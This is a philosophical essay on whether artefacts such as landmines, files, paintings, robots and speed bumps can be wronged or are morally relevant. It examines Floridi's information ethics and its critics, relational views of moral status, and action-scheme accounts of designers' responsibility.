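Whether a mine is a moral patient depends on what others might do to it, not on the harm it causes. The child's injury gives people duties to her and a duty to clear the remaining mines, but it isn't evidence that anything could be bad for a mine. Benefits aren't evidence of this either. If a minefield happens to keep a militia out of a village, the villagers may be glad of the mines, but they don't wrong the mines by blowing them up once the militia has gone.

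Effects alone don't make an artefact a moral agent, so an appeal to agency can't show that it can be wronged either. Philosophers who think people can wrong artefacts have therefore relied on other facts, either about the damage people can do to an artefact or about how much people care for it.

### Evil as damage to an information object

In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders call an action evil because of what it does to whatever receives it. They borrow the term *object* from programming and apply it to both the source and the receiver of an action. An object is a package of data recording what a thing is and what state it is in, together with procedures that determine how it reacts, so a person, a dog and a spreadsheet are all objects. An action is a message from one object to another, and it is evil if it damages, or could damage, the receiver's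 welfare severely and unnecessarily. The worst damage is annihilation. Floridi and Sanders prefer the word "damage" because "harm" suggests a victim with a nervous system.

Philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, such as torture, from natural evil, such as an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders add *artificial evil*, which comes from things people have made, such as a monitor that restarts during an operation because its software clashes with other programs. Much of their paper is about artefacts as sources of evil, and leads towards their account of software as a moral agent. But they also defend *strong* artificial evil, the view that evil can be done to an artificial agent. They see a forerunner in deep ecology, a movement in environmental ethics that considers how a new motorway will affect the rock face in its path.

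The argument for strong artificial evil runs roughly as follows:

1. An action is evil if it severely and unnecessarily damages the welfare of whatever receives it.
2. A program or a file has a welfare, which depends on its data and procedures.
3. Some actions, such as those of computer viruses, damage that welfare severely and unnecessarily.
4. So a program or a file can be a patient of evil, and therefore has moral standing.

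Line 2 is doubtful. A creature's welfare is how well things go for the creature, but a file's data don't determine what would be good or bad for the file. Compressing a file changes nearly all of its data, but its owner may be pleased with the result. A novelist who cuts a chapter destroys part of a document, but whether she damages it depends on what she wants the book to be.

Something can receive a bad action without being wronged by it, although Floridi counts every possible receiver as a moral patient. A vandal who throws a stone through a shop window wrongs the shopkeeper, not the window, even though the stone hits the window.

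Floridi and Sanders use an *entropy structure* to decide which changes count as damage. The state of cyberspace consists of the values of all the data in it, including the programs. People rank the possible states from better to worse, and a worse state has more "entropy". When a program runs, it changes one state into another. Its action is evil if it leads to a worse state from at least one starting state, and good otherwise.

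Suppose a laptop holds the only copy of a student's thesis, along with scraps of data that no program on the machine can reach any more. The more useful data the laptop loses, the worse its owner ranks its state. A clean-up program that removes only unreachable scraps never makes things worse, so its action is good. Another program deletes everything that nobody has opened for a year. Its action is evil by this definition because it would delete somebody's thesis on another laptop, even if it deletes only scraps on this one today. A program that did nothing would count as good.

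This could be a sensible way to vet software, but it doesn't show that anyone owes anything to a file. The thesis and the scraps are both information objects, and deletion destroys both, but the student needs only the thesis. Floridi and Sanders accept that someone has to make a value judgement before anything can be ranked, and they describe the structure as putting "human value judgement" into mathematical form. If so, the mathematics represents how bad a deletion is for people, and gives no reason to think that the file has lost anything. The ranking also applies to the whole system, not to how each object in it fares, and a system can get worse without any object in it being wronged, as when a library loses a book.

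### A little worth for everything

Floridi built a general moral theory, *information ethics*, on the same idea. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, he argues that a thing only has to be an information object to deserve some moral respect, and that everything is one. Brey (2008) explains in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?* that, under this theory, everything, including tables, human beings and specks of dust, has a slight right to persist and flourish. The theory also holds that people have duties to the infosphere as a whole: not to cause entropy in it, to prevent and remove entropy, and to help the infosphere and the things in it flourish.

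Floridi gives everything a worth that is *minimal*, meaning the least that anything can have, and *overridable*, meaning that other moral considerations can outweigh it. Someone who deletes a thousand duplicate photographs to make room for her work has therefore done nothing seriously wrong, and probably nothing wrong at all. The theory matches common sense in most cases, but differs over files that nobody will ever want. Suppose an employee deletes a neat and accurate log of the temperatures in an empty office, five minutes before a recycling firm melts the disk. On the common-sense view this is unobjectionable, but on Floridi's theory the employee had a small reason to leave the log alone, for its own sake.

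According to Brey, Floridi defends this by widening the class of moral patients in steps. Most people think human beings still matter when illness or injury has taken away their reason, so their worth can't come from reason. It must come from something more widely shared, such as the capacity to suffer, which means that animals have worth too. But some people also respect lifeless things, such as great rocks and objects of cultural heritage. The minimum that humans, animals and these things have in common is that they are information objects, so every information object must have some worth.

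Brey agrees that the class should include more than human beings, but rejects the last step for two reasons. First, people can respect a thing without supposing that it has any worth of its own, as when they respect a flag for what it stands for or a neighbour's hammer because the neighbour needs it. Second, living things, rocks and works of art all exist, but that doesn't show that existence gives them worth. Each might have worth for a different reason, and Floridi doesn't explain why a single reason must cover them all.

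Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, replies that he never meant to infer that things have worth from people's respect for them. He thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to exclude something from moral concern, and that people should treat each thing as having worth by default, "until proven guilty". Brey had cited the environmental philosopher Baird Callicott, who holds that people need good reasons before they start to value new things for their own sake. Floridi answers that people once wrongly saw no worth in slaves, women or foreigners. He also thinks that demanding reasons suits hatred better than love, and that nobody should be afraid of respecting the universe too much.

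The history is a good reason to distrust popular opinion, but it doesn't support a presumption in favour of everything. Opponents of slavery didn't need such a presumption, because they could point to what slavery did to the people who suffered it, and their opponents had to ignore or deny this. Nobody can point to anything comparable in the case of the temperature log. Doyle, in *A critique of information ethics*, similarly argues that Floridi gives no adequate reason to extend moral status beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences. Himma, in *There's something about Mary*, finds Floridi's arguments insufficient and his conclusion implausible to ordinary intuition. Floridi would probably discount ordinary intuition, but he would still need an argument.

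### Toxic waste, viruses and pencil marks

Brey's best-known objection is that information ethics seems to value everything equally, so that a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi answers that everything can have some worth without having the same amount, just as all physical things take up space without being the same size. He adds that environmental ethics values all life and still regards culling as a duty. Similarly, people may sometimes be morally required to destroy an information object.

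That reply answers the charge of equality, but Brey had anticipated part of the reply. If a person is worth more than a vat of waste, the extra worth must come from something besides being an information object, since the vat is one too. Information ethics doesn't explain what it is. Anyone choosing between saving the person and saving the vat will think about the person's life and suffering, as they would have without the theory.

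Siponen (2005), in *A Pragmatic Evaluation of the Theory of Information Ethics*, raises the case of computer viruses. Floridi had written that information objects have a right to develop in a way that suits their nature, and a virus is designed to spread. On that view, there seems to be something wrong with anti-virus work, even if letting the virus spread would be worse. Siponen says the same of killing cockroaches suspected of spreading SARS in Hong Kong.

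Floridi can say that other considerations easily outweigh the virus's claim. But when we override a duty to somebody, we usually still owe them something. A woman who misses lunch with a friend to help at a road accident has acted rightly, but she owes the friend an explanation. It is hard to think of anything an engineer might owe a virus after deleting it, or a deminer might owe a mine. Perhaps some claims are so slight that overriding them leaves nothing owed, but then it is difficult to tell a thing with a very slight claim from a thing with no claim.

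One of Siponen's objections seems less fair. He argues that information ethics would condemn nearly everything people do, because erasing a pencil line, thinking and giving off heat all produce entropy. These acts do produce entropy in the physical sense, but the entropy in *Artificial Evil* is a ranking that people choose, and they needn't rank a page as worse for losing a spelling mistake. Floridi contributed to the confusion, though, by defining entropy elsewhere as disorder in a system that carries "energy or information". Siponen is more persuasive when he says that ordinary people have some feeling for pain and happiness but none for entropy. He notes that when Floridi and Sanders want an obvious case of moral importance, they write about the well-being of hospital patients.

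Floridi's deepest reply is that Brey has missed the metaphysical question of whether goodness and being are two aspects of the same thing, as Plato and Spinoza believed in different ways. If they are, everything that exists is good to some extent, whatever anyone thinks of it. Floridi admits that he could agree with Plato and still be wrong. Even if he is right, his theory gives artefacts no special status, because a landmine and a pebble would both have slight worth simply because they exist.

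*Ethics for things* defends information ethics using other theories, including actor-network theory, Daniel Dennett's idea of treating things *as if* they had intentions, and Lorenzo Magnani's account of "moral mediators". These theories may explain why people should pay more attention to things. But a thing can contribute a great deal to what people do, and be easier to understand as if it had aims, even if it cannot be wronged.

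### The medal that stopped a bullet

Most people who would be sorry to see an artefact such as a family violin destroyed care about that particular object, not about information. They feel that smashing it would be a kind of betrayal. This suggests another argument, that a thing becomes a moral patient because people revere, cherish or protect it.

Franssen gives the example of a medal that saved his great-grandfather's life in the trenches by deflecting a bullet. He has reason to cherish it and look after it, but he doesn't think strangers should cherish it too. He would still blame a stranger who carelessly damaged it. The stranger would be at fault for getting in the way of Franssen's feelings about the medal without good reason, not for failing to share them.

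So the stranger has a duty *regarding* the medal, but it is a duty *to* Franssen. One way to tell these apart is to ask whose permission would make the act all right. If Franssen asks the stranger to melt the medal down, the stranger wrongs nobody. But a father can't make it all right for a stranger to hurt his baby, because the stranger's duty is to the baby. The test works even though the baby can't give or refuse permission, because it depends only on whether other people can release the stranger from the duty.

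Franssen adds that a pebble could have deflected the bullet just as well. If being cherished made the medal a moral patient, it would also make the pebble one, and the pebble would presumably lose that status when the family forgot which pebble it was.

Brey draws a similar distinction when he says that people respect a neighbour's property for the neighbour's sake, not for the sake of the property. But he also says that anything that deserves respect is a moral patient, so a present from someone's lover could be one. He thinks information ethics would be more convincing if it were based on this kind of respect. The proposal is reasonable as an account of how to treat things, but "moral patient" then no longer means something that people can wrong, because a burglar who breaks the present wrongs the person who treasured it rather than the present.

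In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Immanuel Kant argues that human beings have duties only to human beings, and that people often mistake duties *with regard to* animals for duties to them. He thought that a man who is cruel to animals weakens the sympathy he needs in his dealings with people, and so fails in a duty to himself. Kant thought that wantonly destroying beautiful things in nature was wrong for a related reason, though they feel nothing.

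Siponen uses this idea against Floridi. Floridi describes a boy who throws stones at abandoned cars for fun, and claims that the usual moral theories have trouble explaining why this is wrong. Siponen answers that a Kantian can object that such games encourage viciousness. If the game really is harmless, Siponen doubts that it is wrong merely because it increases entropy. Nobody minds when a martial artist breaks bricks for fun, though this also increases entropy a little.

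Many people find Kant's explanation unconvincing for animals. Kicking a dog seems wrong mainly because it hurts the dog, and would still be wrong if it made the kicker gentler with people. This objection doesn't apply to the cars. If breaking windscreens left the boy calmer and kinder, and nobody wanted the cars or had to clear up the glass, there would be little to object to. Our duties concerning a car may therefore all be indirect, owed to people rather than to the car.

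### Whether works of art have rights

People don't usually think that an owner does wrong by destroying his own drill, but they judge the destruction of some works of art differently, even when the owner permits it. In 1990 the Japanese businessman Ryoei Saito paid $82.5 million for Van Gogh's *Portrait of Dr. Gachet*, and then suggested that he would have it cremated with him. There was an outcry, although he owned the painting. Franssen thinks most people would agree that burning it would have been wrong.

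If the painting itself had a right, that would explain why Saito's consent wasn't enough. Philosophers of art have discussed whether artworks can have rights. Alan Tormey wrote about "aesthetic rights" in 1973, David Goldblatt asked in 1976 whether works of art have rights, and Francis Sparshott argued that they don't in his 1983 paper "Why Artworks Have No Rights".

We can explain the Saito case without a right of this kind, because the painting matters to many people besides its owner. Franssen says that destroying a work of art usually deprives all of humanity of the chance to use and enjoy it, whereas a manufacturer can generally replace a drill with another just as good. Saito could give up only his own interest in the painting. Franssen also notes that good reproductions preserve some of what the original offers people. A copy can therefore make up for part of the loss to people who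 would have looked at the painting, though even a perfect copy would do nothing to lessen a wrong to the canvas itself.

A supporter of rights for artworks could describe a case with no audience. In 1973 Richard Routley asked whether it would be wrong for the last man on earth to destroy the living things around him, a case that environmental philosophers discuss. Suppose the last man burns the Van Gogh instead. Many people will feel that he shouldn't, even though nobody else is left to miss it.

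That feeling deserves some weight, since it may show that a great painting is worth keeping even when it does nobody any good. But destroying something valuable can be bad without wronging the thing itself, and a painting has a right not to be destroyed only if destroying it would wrong the painting. Artists' habits suggest that people don't really think paintings have rights. A painter who dislikes a portrait may scrape it off and reuse the canvas. Someone might regret the loss, but would hardly accuse the painter of violating the portrait's rights. A defender could answer that the maker of a work has special authority over it. But parents also have special authority over their children, and it doesn't permit them to destroy their children.

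### Whether relationships come before properties

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think a being's moral standing emerges from how people meet it, live with it and respond to it. They think the question discussed so far, whether artefacts have some feature that would let people wrong them, such as an interest in what happens to them, is the wrong one. Philosophers disagree about which feature matters, and Coeckelbergh's doubt that anyone can check for hidden capacities applies here too. Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom encountering another being's face places us under a moral demand before we know what sort of being it is.

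On this *relational* view, an artefact could be a moral patient because of its place in people's lives. In Japan, owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo have held temple funerals for robots beyond repair. Even if an Aibo is only plastic and circuits, what it has become for the family could, on this view, give it moral status.

Søraker, in *The moral status of information and information technologies*, also proposes a relational theory, drawing on Western and East Asian philosophy. He asks whether people should sometimes value information technology as an end in itself. But he defines moral status as an obligation on others to consider a thing's *well-being*, and it is hard to see how a relationship could give well-being to something that had none. A family's love can make an Aibo important to them without making anything good or bad for the Aibo.

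In *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021), Vincent Müller argues that the relational approach has highly problematic consequences and that its supporters haven't given good reasons to adopt it. He takes people's sympathy for machines seriously, but thinks it gives a machine at most a *derived* moral status, which depends on the people who sympathise. The Aibo would then have roughly the same status as Franssen's medal. Müller also points out that real AI systems typically contain no individual that could have moral status. When a company runs one language model on many computers, it isn't obvious whether the moral patient would be the model, a computer or a single conversation.

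The relational view also has trouble with anything nobody cares about. If moral standing came from people's actual affections, a teddy bear that everyone in a town adored would have it, and an orphan whom everyone ignored wouldn't. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel don't want this result. They could reply that relations in their sense aren't affections, and that the orphan makes a demand on the townspeople whether or not they respond.

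That is surely right about the orphan, but nobody cares about an old toaster on a rubbish heap either, and no such demand arises in its case. The natural explanation is that the orphan can be cold, hungry and lonely. If supporters of the relational view accept this, they are relying on the child's properties after all. If they reject it, they need another explanation of why the townspeople are failing the child but not the toaster.

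Their doubts about other minds don't make up for this. Doctors have found that some patients they had diagnosed as vegetative were conscious. Staff who had talked carelessly about such a patient at his bedside would now think they might have been hurting him all along, even though everyone had related to him as someone who couldn't hear. People can be badly wrong about who is a moral patient, which is a good reason to be careful. But they couldn't be wrong if their own responses determined who is one.

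### When harm makes a thing seem to have a mind

Psychologists have found that those responses can change even when the thing itself does not. In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner (2013) described to people beings that most would regard as having little or no mind, such as patients in a vegetative state, robots and corpses. People credited these beings with more of a mind when somebody in the story deliberately harmed them.

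One explanation is that people expect a cruel act to have a victim, so when they read about somebody tormenting a robot and recognise the cruelty, they come to see the robot as something that can suffer. In *Avatars in Pain*, Aleksandra Swiderska and Dennis Küster (2018) found a related effect using pictures, in which visible injuries made both human and robot characters seem to have more of a mind.

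It would be tempting to use these findings in an argument that people can wrong robots:

1. When someone deliberately harms a robot, observers see it as having more of a mind.
2. Whatever observers see as having a mind probably has one.
3. So a robot that someone has deliberately harmed probably has a mind, and people can wrong it.

But the experiments themselves are evidence against line 2. The corpse in the story remains dead when somebody mistreats it. If harm made corpses and robots able to suffer, a vandal could give a robot feelings by attacking it. The attack is far more likely to affect the observers' judgement. An observer's impression that a robot is suffering is therefore weak evidence that anyone has wronged it, since the observer may have that impression only because the act already looked cruel.

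Later surveys covered real and future AI systems. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that about one in five American adults in 2023 believed some AI system was already sentient, meaning able to have feelings. Thirty-eight per cent supported legal rights for *sentient* AI. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers and the American public how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034. The median estimate was 25 per cent among researchers and 30 per cent among the public.

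Like the studies of blame, these surveys measure people's attitudes. They can't show that a machine has feelings, any more than a survey of slave-owners could have shown that slaves had none. The respondents who favoured rights were asked about sentient AI, so their support doesn't suggest that they think popularity or affection is enough for rights. If one in five Americans is right about some existing system, that system can feel something, and it could do so even if nobody believed it.

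## Moral relevance without agency or patienthood

A speed bump can change what a driver ought to do even if it is not a moral agent and cannot be wronged. Johnson, Brey, Illies and Meijers, and Peterson and Spahn all accept something like this. They disagree about how to describe what artefacts contribute and about whether people can morally judge anything besides human actions.

### Moral entities and moral factors

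Johnson calls computer systems *moral entities* but not, by themselves, moral agents. Once a computer is running, it behaves from necessity, as a river does. But people create and deploy computers intentionally, so she thinks computers belong within morality, unlike natural objects. When someone acts with an artefact, the designer, the artefact and the user all contribute to the action, and Johnson wants people to evaluate all three.

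Suppose a clerk uses a program to decide benefit claims. The designer has set it to treat a missing form as a refusal to cooperate, and the clerk confirms whatever it recommends. Judging only the clerk would overlook the designer's decision. The program itself is also worth examining, because it may reject disabled claimants far more often than others without the designer or the clerk noticing.

In a summary of the reprinted paper, Johnson says it is a mistake to apply morality only to the people who use computers. She adds that computers have much in common with other technology, so her reasoning also covers speed bumps, and paper clips too, since people make those on purpose. The term "moral entity" distinguishes artefacts from natural objects, but we can't tell from it what a particular artefact contributes or whether the contribution is good.

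Brey has a more detailed vocabulary for *moral factors*, his term for whatever helps bring about a moral outcome. A factor is positive if it helps people uphold a given moral principle and negative if it hinders them. It is intentional if somebody meant it to have that effect and accidental otherwise. For example, oil that someone pours on a road to make cars crash is an intentional negative factor for safe driving, while oil that leaks from a lorry is an accidental one. A pothole that slows traffic is an accidental positive factor.

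People are moral factors too, but Brey assigns responsibility only to them. He distinguishes *individual ethics*, which studies people's actions and reasons, from *structural ethics*, which studies arrangements of people and things and how to improve them. To find out whether a surveillance camera system protects privacy, someone doing structural ethics would examine the software, the operators' training, the rules they follow and who can enter the room where they watch the screens. They might then recommend a better lock on the door. Structural ethics can also help us judge individuals. A man may have committed a murder partly because he had a gun to hand and friends encouraged him, and Brey thinks such factors can affect how responsible he was.

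### Changing what people can do

Illies and Meijers define an *action scheme* as the range of actions available to a person or group in a given situation, each with some degree of attractiveness.

In their example, a paediatrician is driving to a night shift after a row with her husband. She can drive fast and arrive on time, or drive slowly and perhaps be late. A speed bump leaves her both options but makes driving fast less attractive, because she could damage the car and arrive even later. If she hates her husband and wants to ruin his car, the bump makes driving fast *more* attractive. An artefact's effect on an action scheme therefore depends on its physical make-up, the user's beliefs and desires, and social facts such as the price of repairs.

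Pols (2013), in *How Artefacts Influence Our Actions*, similarly notes that artefacts affect the number and quality of people's options. Selinger, Aguilar and Whyte (2011), in *Action Schemes*, found an inconsistency in Illies and Meijers's original account and suggested how to avoid it. Illies and Meijers replied that an action scheme is only a list of options, which these critics had mistaken for a separate thing that can motivate people. The paediatrician slows down because she doesn't want to damage the car, not because a list makes her.

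Because people can change one another's action schemes, Illies and Meijers hold them responsible for doing so, and call this *second-order responsibility*. An engineer who designs a speed bump has a first-order responsibility to make sure it works, and a second-order responsibility for how it changes the options of everyone who uses the road. Drivers remain fully responsible for what they then choose, and the engineer is not to blame for it.

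Second-order responsibility isn't necessarily weaker. In *Oliver Twist*, Fagin trains boys to pick pockets, and Illies and Meijers consider him worse than his pupil Oliver.

### When more options are better

To say whether an artefact has changed an action scheme for the better, people need some way to compare situations. Peterson and Spahn quote two principles from an article that Illies and Meijers published in 2009. In paraphrase, they are:

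- *More options*: Other things being equal, it is better for people to have more options than fewer.
- *A good option*: One situation is morally better than another if people can do something morally good in it that they cannot do in the other.

Illies and Meijers give the example of a man walking in the Black Forest with a mobile phone. Suppose he meets a hiker with a broken leg. Without the phone, he could stay with her or walk an hour to the nearest village for help. With it, he can also stay and call for help. He now has three options instead of two, so the situation is better according to the more-options principle if nothing else has changed. It is also better according to the good-option principle, because calling for help is a good option he didn't have before.

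The phone also changes what he ought to do. He had no duty to call for help when he couldn't, but now that he has the phone, it would be wrong of him not to. The phone is clearly morally relevant here, and it doesn't have to be an agent to be so.

The good-option principle can lead to a contradiction if the phone changes other things as well. Suppose mobile phones become so common that the village removes its phone box. People with mobiles can now call for help from the forest, which they couldn't do before, but people without them can no longer call from the village. Each situation contains a good option that the other lacks, so the principle implies that each is morally better than the other. The more-options principle avoids this result only because it is limited to cases where other things are equal, which they seldom are when a new technology spreads.

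In their 2014 chapter, Illies and Meijers use a narrower principle, on which one action scheme is morally preferable to another if it differs only in having an extra option that is morally preferable to the others. For example, they think it is better to put first-aid kits in cars, because people can then help effectively after an accident.

This principle avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't settle the case of the village phone box. It also doesn't apply to the speed bump, which only makes an existing option less attractive. In such cases people have to weigh the gains against the losses using some moral theory, and Illies and Meijers deliberately don't choose one.

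An option the user doesn't know about isn't part of that user's action scheme. If a phone has an emergency function that its owner has never discovered, the owner has gained very little from it, even though the designer may think it offers a way to get help. A designer who takes second-order responsibility seriously therefore has a reason to make such a function easy to find.

### Options that nobody uses

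Peterson and Spahn object that an option can't improve a situation if nobody ever takes it. They imagine that the Nazis had invented a gas that caused slightly more pain and death than the one used in the Holocaust. The more-options principle seems to imply that this would have made things better, which is absurd. They then imagine that the new gas was much less harmful, but the Nazis never used it. The good-option principle implies that its availability improved the situation, but Peterson and Spahn think it made things worse or had no moral significance.

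Illies and Meijers can answer both cases with their narrower principle, which requires the extra option to be morally preferable to the others. The Nazis could already have refrained from killing anyone, which was far better than killing people with either gas.

Peterson and Spahn also give a more difficult example, in which engineers invent a technology that could provide enormous amounts of safe, clean energy, but we know for certain that nobody will ever use it. Even the narrower principle implies that people now have a morally preferable action scheme. Peterson and Spahn ask why a merely possible action would make anything better.

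One answer is that opportunities can matter apart from their results. If a guard unlocks a prisoner's cell and the prisoner decides to stay inside, his day may go exactly as before, but most people would still consider the unlocked door an improvement. The answer is less convincing for the energy technology, because people want clean energy mainly for its results. Illies and Meijers could say that people have better opportunities but are no better off. They could also say that an option too expensive for anyone to take improves an action scheme very little, since attractiveness is part of their definition. But their principle, as stated, does not depend on how attractive the extra option is.

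Peterson and Spahn expect Illies and Meijers to appeal to second-order responsibility here, and they reply that giving people options is itself an action. If so, responsibility for it is ordinary first-order responsibility. Illies and Meijers can accept that designing is an ordinary action, because they use "second-order" to remind designers to examine its effects on other people's options, not to name a special kind of duty.

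### Whether a set of actions can be good

Peterson and Spahn also argue that only individual actions can be morally good or bad, not sets of them. All the books in a library may be green, but the set of those books has no colour. Similarly, a set of actions isn't morally good just because it contains good actions. They point out that a consequentialist judges an action by comparing it with the alternatives in the same situation, and they think it makes no sense to compare it with actions in a different situation.

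Illies and Meijers reply that moral philosophers, including consequentialists, already evaluate things other than actions, such as motives and character traits. They describe someone in a trolley with failing brakes whose only two options both involve killing people. They find it natural to say that this situation is morally worse than one with a third option in which nobody dies.

Their reply is persuasive. A set of books has no colour, but it can be large or varied, so the example doesn't show which properties sets can have. People also readily judge that a ballot paper with one name is worse than one with three. Peterson and Spahn themselves compare situations when they deny that the unused gas would have made a situation better. They could say they did this only for the sake of argument, but the comparison is easy to understand.

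The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Peterson and Spahn accept that people deserve praise for making good actions possible. They think good options are valuable, like penicillin, as a means to something else. Illies and Meijers want to make a stronger claim, and the energy example suggests they need a better argument for it.

Peterson and Spahn also object that natural events, like technology, change people's options. A carbon-fibre yacht helps a sailor get from Syracuse to Athens faster, but a storm or a new volcanic island can affect the voyage at least as much. They conclude that action schemes don't explain what is morally special about technology.

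Illies and Meijers answer that people are responsible only for changes linked to intentional actions. Nobody is responsible for an earthquake, but engineers are responsible for whether people have enough options when an earthquake damages a nuclear power station. This explains why designers have duties. It also means that, since the yacht and the storm both change what the sailor can do, the moral difference between them comes from the people who built the yacht. Illies and Meijers can accept this because they don't think the yacht is an agent.

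### The bomb in the suitcase

Peterson and Spahn call their own position the *Weak Neutrality Thesis*, and contrast it with a *Strong Neutrality Thesis*.

| Claim | Strong Neutrality Thesis | Weak Neutrality Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts are never moral agents | Accepts | Accepts |
| Artefacts are never morally responsible for their effects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Artefacts never affect the moral evaluation of an action | Accepts | Rejects |

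The weak thesis also includes the claim that actions, unlike sets of actions, are right or wrong.

Peterson and Spahn use the example of the terrorist with the suitcase to argue against the strong thesis. Anyone who thinks consequences have at least some moral importance should accept that putting an atomic bomb in the suitcase can change the moral evaluation of pressing the button. This would be impossible if artefacts could never affect the evaluation of an action. The example doesn't count against the weak thesis, because we can explain the difference without calling the bomb an agent or holding it responsible.

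Peterson and Spahn go further and say that it doesn't matter morally whether the terrorist presses the button if the suitcase is empty. That seems wrong, because he believes he is about to kill ten million people. But their argument doesn't need this claim. It only needs some moral difference between the cases, and the difference between mass murder and attempted mass murder is enough.

They also consider whether the example conflicts with their refusal to compare situations, since a suitcase with a bomb and an empty one are different situations. They answer that pressing the button is the same *generic action* in both, and that artefacts can affect how people should evaluate generic actions. This makes their position consistent. But if people can compare the same kind of action in two situations, it is harder to see why they can't also compare the options.

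The word "neutrality" makes the weak thesis sound more controversial than it is. Apart from the claim about sets of actions, Illies and Meijers could accept all of it, and so could Brey. Pitt denies that artefacts contain values, but that is a separate question.

### An ambulance at a speed bump

In a hypothetical case, an engineer designs a speed bump for the road outside a school, and fewer cars hit children. One night an ambulance driver brakes for the bump because a jolt could harm her patient. The patient dies soon after reaching the hospital, and the doctors think he would have lived if he had arrived slightly earlier. The engineer knew that ambulances used the road, and he could have chosen a narrower bump that an ambulance can straddle.

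| Position | The bump | The driver | The designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | It is a moral entity because people made it and put it there on purpose, but it isn't an agent by itself. | She is a human agent whose action the bump helps to shape. | His intentions and his design need moral evaluation along with the bump and her driving. |
| Brey | It is an intentional positive factor for safety near the school and an accidental negative factor for saving the patient. | She is a moral agent and also a factor in the outcome. | He may share responsibility with others, such as the council. |
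| Illies and Meijers | It makes driving fast less attractive. | She is responsible for her choice among the options she had. | He has a second-order responsibility for the options he left her. |
| Peterson and Spahn | It is not an agent and not responsible, but it can affect whether driving fast is right. | Her decision to brake can be right or wrong. | His decision to use this design can be right or wrong. |

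On all four views, the bump is not to blame for the death and the engineer may be, but each view draws attention to a different part of the case. Johnson's account fits the case least neatly, because the council is using the bump to control the driver, who isn't really using it herself. Brey's account shows that the bump helps with one moral aim and hinders another, though it doesn't settle which matters more. Illies and Meijers's account leads naturally to the narrower bump, which would have given the driver a better option. Peterson and Spahn reach the same criticism of the engineer more simply, by asking whether he should have chosen this design given what he knew.

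Suppose instead that no ambulance ever needs to use the road in an emergency. Illies and Meijers can still say that the bump left ambulance crews with worse options than they could have had. Peterson and Spahn wouldn't call the set of options morally worse, but they could say that the engineer took a needless risk. On both views, he should have chosen the narrower bump.

The positions differ more clearly if a pothole delays the ambulance. Because nobody made the pothole on purpose, it isn't a moral entity in Johnson's sense. Brey would call it an accidental moral factor. Illies and Meijers would ask whether the council should have repaired it, and Peterson and Spahn could say it affects whether driving fast is right. A highway authority would probably find the broader descriptions more useful because it has to deal with potholes as well as bumps.

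### What the labels change in practice

None of these positions implies that the bump is to blame, but the choice of words could still influence whom people blame. Peterson and Spahn worry that people who give artefacts a moral role beyond their causal one may blame bombs and chemicals for atrocities and pay too little attention to the people who used them. They present this as a practical concern, not as proof that any of the theories is inconsistent. The concern applies more to Hanson, who shares moral responsibility between people and things, than to Illies and Meijers, who assign it only to people. In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, Giere (2008) replied to Hanson that being a causally necessary part of a larger whole does not make an object morally responsible.

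There is little evidence about whether calling a machine an agent leads people to blame its makers less. Friedman and Millett found that some students blamed computers for errors, but this doesn't show what effect the label itself has.

Blame can also shift from designers to users. The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" directs attention to whoever fired the gun and away from whoever designed or sold it. Investigators who ignored the speed bump might likewise ask only why the ambulance driver braked. The Weak Neutrality Thesis doesn't support such a narrow inquiry, but someone who hears only that artefacts are "neutral" might think it does.

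Blame also isn't a fixed amount to be divided between people and things. Illies and Meijers allow that a driver may be less responsible if he didn't know how quickly a new car accelerated, but they deny that the car takes on the rest of the responsibility. A designer's second-order responsibility doesn't reduce the user's responsibility either. The inquiry could therefore blame the engineer without blaming the ambulance driver any less, or blame neither of them, and in either case it wouldn't have to assign any remaining blame to the bump.

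Calling artefacts agents might still help designers notice what their products do. Johnson and Noorman think it can draw attention to the importance of decisions about making and using things, but warn that it can also hide the people whose work makes those things function. Calling a speed bump an agent may lead an engineer to take it more seriously, but it doesn't tell him what to check.

Designers can miss how a product will change people's behaviour. According to Illies and Meijers, energy-saving light bulbs seem to have encouraged people to leave their lights on for longer, because doing so had become cheap. Designers might have foreseen this by asking how the bulbs would change the appeal of switching off the light, but not by asking whether a bulb is an agent.

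Illies and Meijers recommend asking which actions a building's design allows and which it makes attractive or unattractive to particular users. The engineer could ask the same about his speed bump for motorists, cyclists and ambulance crews, and would find that the crews have no good option. If he followed Brey's approach, he would also look beyond the bump. Perhaps nobody has told the ambulance service where the bumps are, in which case a map might save more time than a new design.

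These questions can be hard to answer without research. The Pruitt-Igoe housing project, designed in 1951 for poor tenants, suffered so much crime that the authorities demolished it after about twenty years. Some critics blamed its impersonal buildings, while others blamed poor construction, racial segregation and welfare law. Illies and Meijers suggest studying similar groups of people who live under the same rules in different buildings. In the same way, the engineer could compare ambulance journeys on similar roads with and without bumps. The council would then know how much the bumps delay ambulances, but it would still have to decide how much delay to accept to protect the children.
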